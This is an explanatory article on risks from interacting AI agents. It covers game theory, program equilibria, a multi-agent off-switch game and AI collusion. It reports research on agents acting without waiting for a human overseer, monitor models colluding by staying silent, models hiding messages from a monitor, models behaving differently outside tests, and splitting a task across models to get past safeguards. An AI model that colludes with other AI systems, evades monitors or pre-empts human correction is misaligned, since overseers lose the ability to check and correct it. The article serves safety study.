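# When AI systems interact: transparency, simulation, commitment and collusion

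## Why AI systems that are safe alone can be unsafe together

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps, such as repairing a program or managing a shop's stock. Most recent agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Developers mostly test agents one at a time, with one model, one user and one task. These tests do not show how a group of agents will behave, because each agent's best move in a group depends on what the others do.

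Groups of AI agents already do work that ranges from trading million-dollar assets to recommending actions to commanders in battle, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey with 44 authors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls a rise in real-world interactions between agents "imminent" in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), but says it is very uncertain what those interactions will look like at scale.

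Developers still report few tests of how AI models behave in groups. In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the Cooperative AI Foundation published Anderson's review *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. It found almost no such tests in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena, in which models run competing businesses, and some basic tests in the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

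An experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024), which Hammond and colleagues recount, shows how much a single-model test can miss. The researchers tried to get models to write code with security holes. Individual models did so less than 3% of the time, because the capable ones refused and the compliant ones lacked the skill. When the researchers gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts to Claude 3 Opus and the objectionable parts to Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards they had bypassed, the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

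In that experiment a person split up the work, so one could call it ordinary misuse. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied teams that pursued a business goal and that nobody had designed to bypass safeguards. The teams often behaved less ethically than the same model working alone. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from how the team divides and passes on its work. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) suggests that this happens because each agent stays within its own role, which leaves no agent responsible for a safety goal that belongs to the whole system. The paper suggests making agents aware of such goals and giving them authority to pursue them, but an agent with authority to step outside its role is also harder to confine.

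### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how closely the agents' goals match.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to reach it together. For the survey, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. Either model would have driven well among copies of itself, but when the two shared a simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenarios. Two copies without the special training failed in 2.

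The survey uses "conflict" broadly, for any case where agents with partly different goals end up with an outcome that all of them could have improved on, such as war or overfishing. Piatti and colleagues (2024) had 15 language models share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. Those models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

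Collusion is the opposite problem, in which agents cooperate when someone does not want them to. The standard example is sellers who jointly keep prices high at their customers' expense.

Better models should help with miscoordination, since most of it results from poor communication. Hammond and colleagues do not expect the same for conflict and collusion. In those cases, the agents' own goals work against the outcome people want, and more capable agents may pursue those goals more effectively.

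The survey also lists seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures: information asymmetries (some agents know what others do not), network effects (a small change spreads through many connected agents), selection pressures (training or the market rewards bad conduct), destabilising dynamics (agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops), problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (the group acquires goals or abilities that no member has), and multi-agent security (attacks that need many agents or target the connections between them).

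### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory has a standard model of how sensible choices lead to a bad result. The police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by testifying against them. The table lists player 1's payoff first, and higher payoffs are better.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
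| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Player 1 does better by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for player 2. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A Nash equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it can be bad for every player, and many games have more than one. An examiner who studied either suspect alone would find no error in their reasoning.

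### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

The same kind of analysis applies to corrigibility, a property that safety researchers care about a great deal. An agent is corrigible if it accepts human correction, including being switched off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of corrigible agents is not necessarily corrigible as a group.

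They start from a game for one agent that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. The agent is considering an action worth *u* to a human, but it does not know *u*. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait for the human to approve or stop the action. If the human knows *u* and always chooses correctly, they will approve the action when *u* is positive and stop it when *u* is negative. Acting at once is then never better than waiting, so the agent's uncertainty about *u* gives it a reason to defer to the human.

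Real overseers make mistakes. The model represents this with a number β, and the larger β is, the closer the human's choice comes to a coin toss. Suppose the agent's belief about *u* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent waits exactly when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). If σ and β both equal 1, the range is −0.5 to 0.5. Outside the range, the agent is confident enough that it expects to lose more from the human's errors than it gains from the human's knowledge.

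Now add a second agent. The paper calls an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when every other agent is switched off. It calls a group corrigible if two things hold: everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium, and in no Nash equilibrium does any agent do strictly better by acting or switching off than by waiting. (Only equilibria without randomised choices count.)

An earlier version of the paper has an easier example, in which two nations each have an AI system that watches for cyber threats. In the payoffs that Agrawal and colleagues assign, each system gets 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. With the other switched off, each system would rather wait, which gets it 5, than act, which gets it 4. When both are on, there are two equilibria, and nothing about either system alone determines which one they reach. Both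 wait if each expects the other to wait, but if each expects the other to act, both act and each gets 3 instead of 6.

The published version replaces this with a case where the good equilibrium disappears. A firm has two possible advertising campaigns, an agent in charge of each, and one human manager over both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the joint value is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β equal to 1. The table shows what each agent expects under its own beliefs, with agent 1's value first.

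| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the other agent is off, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), so both are individually corrigible. But if both are on and waiting, agent 1 can raise its payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching its campaign without asking. Agent 2 then gets 0.10 by launching and 0.03 by waiting, so it launches too. Neither then gains by going back to waiting, and this is the only equilibrium. By their own estimates, both agents would have done better if both had waited.

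The agents launch first to rule out an extra option for the manager. If an agent waits, the manager can run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

The proof depends on how the values of the two actions combine. If the value of both together is the sum of their separate values, a group of any number of agents is corrigible exactly when its members are. This is because the other agents' contributions add equally to an agent's payoffs for acting, waiting and switching off, so they don't affect its choice. Small departures from the sum can break this result. For example, an agent might expect its own action to be worth 0.4, which is within the limit of 0.5, while the two actions together bring a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent acts, this agent's action then adds 0.55, so it no longer waits.

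Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure under many other ways of combining values in a model and call it the norm, but they don't measure how often deployed agents will behave this way. The advertising example is also a close case, with a belief of 0.48 against a limit of 0.5 and preferences that differ by one or two hundredths. The model has a single overseer, and its agents choose simultaneously, cannot talk to one another and do not learn. If they could communicate, they might agree to wait, or they might mislead each other. The theorem does show that we cannot infer that a group is safe from the fact that each agent passed.

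### Cooperation over many rounds

The suspects meet only once, but most agents in a market or a shared codebase will meet again, which changes the calculation. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. It can also be interpreted as the probability that there will be a next round.

Suppose both players follow a harsh rule: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever. A player who sticks to cooperation gets 3 in every round, which is worth

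3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*).

A player who defects now gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, because the other player never cooperates again and the best reply to permanent defection is to defect as well. That is worth

5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Cooperation holds if 3/(1 − *d*) is at least 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* ≥ 1/2. The threshold is 1/2 because defecting gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, and at *d* = 1/2 all the later rounds together count as much as the present one. At *d* = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At *d* = 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 and defection 5.25, so cooperation breaks down.

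Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain, because both players always defecting is also an equilibrium, whatever *d* is. Cooperation requires that the rounds have no known end. If both players know which round is last, they will both defect in it because they have nothing left to lose. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Each player must also be able to see what the other did. Under the harsh rule, a single mistake or misreading ends cooperation for good. Something like this happened in the resource-sharing experiment. When one model took too much, others often responded by taking more, and the resource ran out faster.

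Software also pushes *d* towards 1 by shortening the rounds. A seller that can answer a rival's price cut within an hour gives the next round nearly full weight, because it is only an hour away. When sellers print one catalogue a year, a seller that undercuts its rivals keeps the gain for a year before they can punish it.

### When cooperation is collusion

This arithmetic is the same whether cooperation is good or bad. In the story of the two suspects it is arguably bad, because they cooperate at the expense of the police, who put them in separate cells to prevent it. Two delivery robots that agree on who goes through a door first do no harm, but two bidders who agree on who wins an auction cheat the seller.

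Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms people outside the group or defeats the purpose of the setting the agents were put in. Lawyers and economists usually add that it is secret and breaks some rule. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion more widely, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, because it is hard to attribute an intention to a simple trading algorithm and existing law may not cover what it does. An algorithm may also learn that colluding is profitable even though its developer didn't want it to collude, and language models running simulated businesses have formed cartels. A drawback of the wider definition is that somebody has to say what the setting was for, and the people in it may disagree.

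Economists distinguish explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, which they sustain by watching and reacting to one another without any agreement or message. The harsh rule from the last section works without messages, so it can support tacit collusion. The distinction may be less clear for AI agents, because two copies of one model can make the same choice due to their shared training, without signalling to each other.

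This matters beyond markets because many plans for making AI safe rely on AI systems that check one another. A developer may use one model to monitor another model's work, or to attack the other model to find its weaknesses. These arrangements assume that the two models have different goals. If the models cooperate, the check fails, and the human who relies on it may see only a report that no problems were found.

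Restricting what the systems can say to each other is an obvious defence, but hidden messages can get past it. Motwani and colleagues (2024) asked one language model to hide a message in harmless-looking text for a second to decode, while an equally capable third model monitored them. With no training for the task, GPT-4 succeeded undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time. The researchers had instructed the models to do this, so the result shows their ability to hide messages, not their inclination to do so. Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that developers can avoid collusion fairly easily by varying the systems' objectives, training data and design as well as limiting their communication. He may be right, but Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of whether existing safety schemes would still work if the systems colluded.

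### Reading, running and binding

The suspects in their cells have to guess what each other will do, because neither can read the other's mind, simulate the other's decision, or make a credible promise. People get around these limits with contracts, reputations and long acquaintance, but software can do so more directly.

Transparency is how much one agent can learn about another's inner workings. It is full when an agent can read the other's code and partial when it gets only a signal. Even full access is of limited use in practice, because a language model consists mostly of billions of numbers that nobody can interpret just by reading them. Hammond and colleagues note that mutual code-reading, which theorists have studied since the 1980s, has yet to find practical applications.

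Simulation means running a copy or model of another agent to see what it would do. It does not require understanding the agent's code. The same program can run many times on different inputs, so one agent could in principle put another through a hundred trial negotiations before the real one, which nobody can do with a human counterpart.

Commitment, in game theory, means binding oneself to an action, or to a rule for choosing one, so that it cannot be changed later. For example, an AI system can be built to erase a secret it was told, which a person cannot reliably do, and a partner who can verify this may share more. The ability to commit also makes threats believable, not just promises.

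All three matter even in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. A player that can find out beforehand what the other will do can cooperate only if the other player does too, so the other player can no longer earn 5 by defecting.

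## Programs that read each other's source code

The most direct way to find out what a program will do is to read its code. Game theorists study this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each of two people submits a program instead of picking an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The two people then receive the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs for those outputs. There is one round, and they cannot change their programs after submitting them.

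A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game of choosing programs, meaning a pair of programs in which neither author could get a higher payoff by handing in a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but the idea is older. According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), Ken Binmore suggested in the 1980s that players modelled as computers could exchange their code before a game. Even then, Binmore thought it irrational to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard disagreed, and each described a program that cooperates.

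The programs can also represent institutions. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that one company can read another's bylaws, which set out that company's conduct much as source code sets out a program's.

### Cooperating only with identical code

McAfee's and Howard's program compares the other program's text with its own, which it can reproduce by a standard programming trick. It cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise.

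If both authors hand in this program, they get 3 each. If one of them switches to any other program, the texts differ, so the other author's program defects. The author who switched then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 3, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against a program that always defects. Reading code, like repeating the game, makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

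This program's weakness is that it responds to how the other program's code is worded, not to what the code does. If one author adds a comment, a note to human readers that the computer skips, the two programs still work the same way, but their texts differ, so both defect. Barasz and colleagues call the program CliqueBot because each version cooperates only with its clique of exact copies. An author could add a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to vet each one in advance, and the program would still defect against any cooperative program that isn't on the list.

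### Cooperating on proof

A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does. If both programs do this, they may never finish. FairBot, a program designed by Barasz and colleagues, searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

FairBot may search without limit, so no real computer could run it. Critch and colleagues study a limited version called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which goes through every possible proof of up to *k* symbols. A proof here is a text in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a simple program can check it. Such proofs can be about programs because logicians can express a program's behaviour as a statement about numbers.

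No opponent can exploit DUPOC. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates too, and as long as the axioms are true, an opponent proved to cooperate does cooperate. DUPOC may get 1, 3 or 5, but never 0 while its opponent gets 5.

When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, both copies cooperate if *k* is large enough. This result is less obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it first proves that the other cooperates. That seems to create an endless regress, which no proof of *k* symbols could contain, in which case both searches would fail and both copies would defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% of them expected defection.

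The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if *p* has a proof in the system, then *p* is true", it can also prove *p*. The system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, even though one expects this of proofs. It can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway.

Let *p* be the statement that two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other. Their code makes "if *p* has a proof, then *p* is true" easy to prove, because each copy cooperates when it finds a proof of cooperation. Löb's theorem then implies that *p* has a proof, which the copies find, so they cooperate.

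The proof of the theorem avoids the regress by using a sentence *L* that refers to itself: "If *L* has a proof, then the programs cooperate." Leaving aside the limit on length, the argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose *L* has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that *L* has one.
2. By *L*, the programs cooperate if *L* has a proof. Combining this with step 1 gives a proof that the programs cooperate.
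3. Given such a proof, the programs do cooperate, because of how their authors wrote them.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if *L* has a proof, the programs cooperate. But that is *L* itself, so these steps are a proof of *L*.
5. Since *L* has a proof, the programs cooperate.

None of the steps assumes that the programs cooperate. The argument uses only one fact about them, in step 3, which is that they cooperate if they find a proof that they will. The same argument doesn't show that they defect, because they defect only when the search finds no proof of cooperation, not when it finds a proof of defection.

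Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, so the result applies to programs that always finish. It holds for every *k* above some threshold, but the proof does not give the threshold's value. Searching for a proof by trying every text in alphabetical order would also take far too long, but Critch and colleagues note that the programs could try a known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that an ordinary computer could run two such programs, but leave open how much the two could differ.

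The two programs can cooperate even if their source code differs. Barasz and colleagues give the argument for two separately written FairBots. Let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates and *B* the statement that the second does. A proof of *A* makes the second cooperate and a proof of *B* makes the first cooperate, so a proof of "*A* and *B*" would make "*A* and *B*" true. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of "*A* and *B*". This works even if the programs are written in different languages, and in many cases even if they use different axioms.

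Two copies of DUPOC also form a program equilibrium. An author who switches to another program can get 3, 1 or 0 against DUPOC, but not 5, so switching cannot beat the 3 from mutual cooperation.

### A more generous program does worse

Critch and colleagues compare DUPOC with its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. CUPOD gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt and never defects against a cooperator, so one would expect it to find cooperation more easily. The table shows the payoffs when *k* is large, with the payoff of the program on the left first.

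| | Always cooperate | Always defect | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Always defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| DUPOC | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| CUPOD | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

DUPOC does at least as well as CUPOD against each of the four opponents. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other. A proof of defection would make them defect, so, again by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and they find it. When *k* is very small, they cooperate because no proof fits within the limit, so in this case more capacity to inspect the other program leads them to defect.

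Critch and colleagues apply their results to institutions. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. Before opening their books to each other, they should adopt a policy more like DUPOC's, under which each cooperates once it knows that the other will. Barasz and colleagues, more cautiously, do not think their results apply straightforwardly to governments or companies.

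*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of how DUPOC and CUPOD play against each other, for one particular proof system. In that system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof always gives another valid proof of the same length. CUPOD is DUPOC with the two words swapped, so their searches must both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate while CUPOD defected, which is impossible because no opponent can exploit DUPOC. So both searches fail, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. DUPOC doesn't find a proof that CUPOD cooperates because no such proof fits within *k* symbols.

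Even specialists get such cases wrong. Critch and colleagues describe a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In an exercise they mark as easy, they state that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. But Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large *k* DIMCID defects against every program. If DIMCID finds a proof, it defects, so the condition "I cooperate" is false. In logic, an if-statement with a false condition is true, whatever the opponent does. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

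Duclaux and colleagues guarded against mistakes like this by writing their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. The researchers did not have to trust the agents, because Lean rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. This shows that language models can help prove how such programs behave, though these programs are only a few lines long and people designed the definitions and theorems.

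### Matches that are still open

DUPOC cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. They argue that an opponent that cooperates regardless gives no reason to cooperate back, and that many things one could describe as such an opponent, such as a cold virus, deserve no consideration. Their PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. With unlimited proofs, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, gets 5 against unconditional cooperators, and still cannot be exploited.

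It is unknown whether PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC when proof length is limited. To cooperate, PrudentBot would need to prove that DUPOC defects against a program that always defects. DUPOC defects in that case because its proof search fails, so PrudentBot needs a proof of at most *k* symbols that no proof of *k* symbols exists for some other statement. Nobody knows whether such short proofs exist. Duclaux and colleagues show that if PrudentBot can find them, it cooperates with DUPOC and with its own copies, and otherwise both pairs defect. Barasz and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing stronger axioms in the second search, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that this solution does not work when the difficulty is the length of the proof.

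The same question affects other matches. Among 12 programs, Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings and showed that the other nine depend on that question.

No program is best against every opponent, because one can always write an opponent that defects only against that program. Games with several good outcomes are also unsolved. Two programs like FairBot can turn such a game into a bargaining problem, but proof search does not determine which outcome they should settle on. Three programs dividing a prize that any two can claim also face the question of which two will join together.

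### Reading a neural network

Everything so far assumes that a program can work out what another will do by reading its code. One objection is that a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, don't state the rule it follows the way code does. DUPOC would defect against a language model unless it found a proof, based on billions of these numbers, that the model would cooperate. Critch and colleagues acknowledge that DUPOC rewards only cooperation it can verify, so an opponent whose code is too tangled to verify gets nothing for cooperating.

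Size is also a problem, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. If two networks read each other's weights, at least one of them must take in a network at least as large as itself, but most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. At the time, the researchers knew of no project that had successfully trained general-purpose networks to read other networks' weights.

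Critch and colleagues reply that their results may not depend on formal logic. An agent needs to be able to derive beliefs from other beliefs, represent those derivations, and reason about the resources they require. They argue that any system with general intelligence has reason to acquire these abilities. They also show that programs can cooperate without being certain of each other's actions. Suppose each program cooperates with probability *r* if it can prove that the other cooperates with probability at least *r*. Two copies then both cooperate with probability at least 2*r* − 1, which is 0.8 when *r* is 0.9.

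This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the program with probabilities still has to prove something about its opponent. Reasoning about other agents is also of little use without a reliable description of them. The results fit short programs with clear rules much better than they fit language models. Even for a short program, the code that the opponent reads must be the code that actually runs, and Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code one of the most artificial parts of their setting. They conclude only that intelligent agents can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, not that they will.

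### Cooperation with partial information

An agent may not need to understand all of another's code. Suppose two players each submit a program that cooperates unless a signal flags the opponent as a defector. The signal flags a defector with probability *q* and never flags a cooperator.

If both authors keep to this program, each gets 3. An author who switches to a program that always defects gets 5 when the signal misses it and 1 when the signal catches it, which on average is

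5(1 − *q*) + *q* = 5 − 4*q*.

Cooperation holds if the defector's expected payoff is at most 3. The defector gains 2 if it goes undetected and loses 2 if it is caught, so *q*, the probability that it is caught, must be at least 1/2. False alarms lower the expected payoff for both cooperators. If each program independently mistakes a cooperator for a defector one time in ten, the expected payoff from keeping to the program falls from 3 to 2.89, and *q* must be at least about 0.53.

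Oesterheld and colleagues study a different signal. Each program receives a single number that measures how different the two programs are. The number could come from a mediator, or the agents might observe that they share a code base. Each program's author chooses a threshold, and the program cooperates if the number it receives is no larger than the threshold. In their example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. A lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, and the other payoffs are the same as in the table of the two suspects.

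If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate and each author gets 3. If one author lowers their threshold to 0.9 to defect a little more often, the gap becomes 0.1. Their program then cooperates with probability 0.8 and the other's with probability 0.9. The author gains 0.2 on average by defecting but loses 0.3 because the other program defects more. Their payoff falls to 2.9, so they have no incentive to be slightly less cooperative than the opponent. But if a lone defector got 5, the same change would raise the author's payoff to 3.08, and cooperation at these thresholds would break down. Whether similarity supports cooperation therefore depends on the payoffs as well as the signal.

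The researchers also prove that a single number can in principle work as well as full access to the code. For any outcome in which each player gets at least what they could secure on their own, some signal with a value of 0 or 1 makes that outcome an equilibrium. However, the signal in their proof is designed for the particular outcome, and it is 0 only if both players submit exactly the intended programs. In effect, whoever supplies the signal runs CliqueBot's test for them. A real measure of similarity may not separate the intended programs from others correctly.

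### Training networks to cooperate with similar ones

Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma to see whether they could learn this kind of cooperation. A network cooperated by reproducing one complex mathematical function and defected by reproducing another, and it could also do something in between. Each network received −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both defected. The researchers trained the two networks in turn, adjusting each to score as high as possible against the other.

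Networks that started from random settings generally ended up defecting. In all 26 such runs, at least one network scored below −5, and the average score was about −5.26. The researchers explain that a policy of cooperating with similar networks benefits a network only if its opponent already has such a policy. Until then, the best response is to defect.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated networks. This taught it to cooperate when the observed difference was small and to defect as the difference grew. The two networks then trained against each other as before, and 26 of the 28 pairs reached partial cooperation. The average score over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little closer to full cooperation than to mutual defection.

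The experiment shows that some cooperation survives selfish training, but not that selfish training produces it on its own, because the second group learned to cooperate with copies before it faced a real opponent. The networks cooperated almost fully after this preparation, then quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. Random networks are also easy to tell from copies, and the method may fail against an opponent that has learned to look similar while defecting more.

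Oesterheld and colleagues knew of only one earlier published work on machine learning in program equilibrium, a 2020 experiment by Hutter. Its programs had a fixed structure, with only a few settings to learn. There too, agents that only learned a best response to each other failed to cooperate, while agents whose learning methods accounted for how the opponent would learn cooperated.

### When an agent can defect unnoticed

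A signal can carry a lot of information and still be useless for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues make this precise with a "transparency map". For each program an author might submit, the map gives the opponent's program a list of probabilities over all the programs it might be facing. Under full transparency, the true program always gets probability 1. With no transparency, the list is the same whatever the author submits.

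An author has undetectable deviations if they can always change their program's action without changing what the opponent's program receives. More exactly, for any program the author might submit, any list of probabilities it might receive, and either action, there must be another program that takes that action on receiving that list and that the opponent cannot distinguish from the original.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both authors have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. As with the off-switch game, the result covers only equilibria without randomised choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Suppose two programs cooperate in equilibrium. One author can replace their program with a lookalike that defects. The opponent's program receives the same list as before, so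 it still cooperates, and the author gets 5 instead of 3. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium.

The usefulness of information about an agent depends on whether it is tied to the agent's behaviour. Learning which company built an agent, for example, may help little if the company could have built a cooperative or an uncooperative version with the same label. Similarly, if one agent knows another only from its answers to test questions, the second agent can behave differently on everything outside the test. Tests deter this only if the tested agent can't tell them from the real situation.

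### How much transparency is enough?

Duclaux and colleagues calculated how cooperation among eight programs changes with transparency. Four of the programs are in the table above, and the other four test how the opponent behaves towards other programs. Each program received 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When only one program defected, it received 3 and the other received −1.

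Under full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. In one the programs always cooperate, in another they always defect, and in the third both cooperate with probability 11/18. DUPOC is the only program that every fully cooperative equilibrium requires, and both players must use it with probability at least 1/9.

To see which equilibrium would emerge, the researchers simulated populations in which a program spreads when it earns more than the average. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. In most, it coexisted with programs that would be easy to exploit on their own. When the researchers added two programs, one of which cooperates with everything except DUPOC, full cooperation emerged in 97.5% of the populations.

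The researchers next gave each program an imprecise signal about its opponent, in the form of probabilities concentrated on programs similar to the real one. They measured similarity in two ways, by how the programs behave and by how their code looks. The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Picking out one program among eight takes three yes-or-no answers, so a signal with a transparency level of 0.5 gives as much information as one and a half answers.

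Each program now cooperated if the total probability of opponents it would cooperate with reached a set level, called caution. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
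| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appeared abruptly at the threshold. With a caution of 0.8 and the signal based on behaviour, at a transparency of 0.47 every equilibrium was mutual defection, while at 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

DUPOC shows why more caution requires more transparency. It cooperates with three of the eight programs, so with no information their total probability is 3/8. This is below every level in the table, so DUPOC defects against everyone. The signal must raise the probability to the required level when the opponent is a cooperator, but not when it is a defector. DUPOC also loses its guarantee against exploitation, because the real opponent may not be one of the programs that raised the total.

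These numbers come from a very limited setting. Players can choose only among eight known programs, so nobody can write a new one to fool the signal, and the numbers cover only one set of payoffs. The thresholds also assume an answer to the open question about proof lengths. If that answer is wrong, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but full cooperation is also possible in some ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues expect cooperation to rise with transparency in advanced language models too, but they did not test any.

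### The same theorem supports collusion

These results, like those for repeated games, also apply to harmful cooperation. Suppose two models check each other's work, and their developer rewards each for reporting the other's faults. Each model may do better by reporting, though both would prefer that neither did. Duclaux and colleagues note that this is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent. Two models that worked like DUPOC would therefore both stay silent.

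Some common defences against collusion would not prevent this. The two programs send no messages, so there is nothing to intercept. They meet only once, so preventing them from building up a history doesn't help. The guarantee against exploitation is an advantage in an honest trading partner, but it also makes collusion safer, because neither program stays silent unless it has proved that the other will.

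Duclaux and colleagues suggest that developers treat what agents can learn about one another as part of a system's design. Based on their theorem on undetectable deviations, a developer could make sure that any monitor might be a version that reports honestly, and that the model it watches cannot tell the versions apart. A model could then no longer make its silence depend on recognising a partner that will also stay silent. This is harder when the monitor and the model it watches are copies of one model, since each may learn a lot about the other by examining its own behaviour.

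Duclaux and colleagues expect interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, to help identify the features that let one agent reason about another. People want interpretability tools so they can check whether a model is safe, but the same tools could make it easier for models to collude if models can use them on each other.

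## Players that can simulate one another

An agent can predict what a neural network will do by simply running it, whereas predicting it by proof requires reasoning about billions of numbers. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that simulation works even if nobody can interpret the network. Simulation also avoids CliqueBot's weakness, because two programs that behave the same way get the same treatment even if their code differs.

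If two programs each simulate the other and copy its action, neither ever outputs an action. The first program runs the second, which runs a copy of the first, which runs a copy of the second, and so on.

### Cooperating now and then without looking

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) fixes this with one extra line of code. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move. Oesterheld calls this program the ε-grounded FairBot, shortened here to "grounded FairBot".

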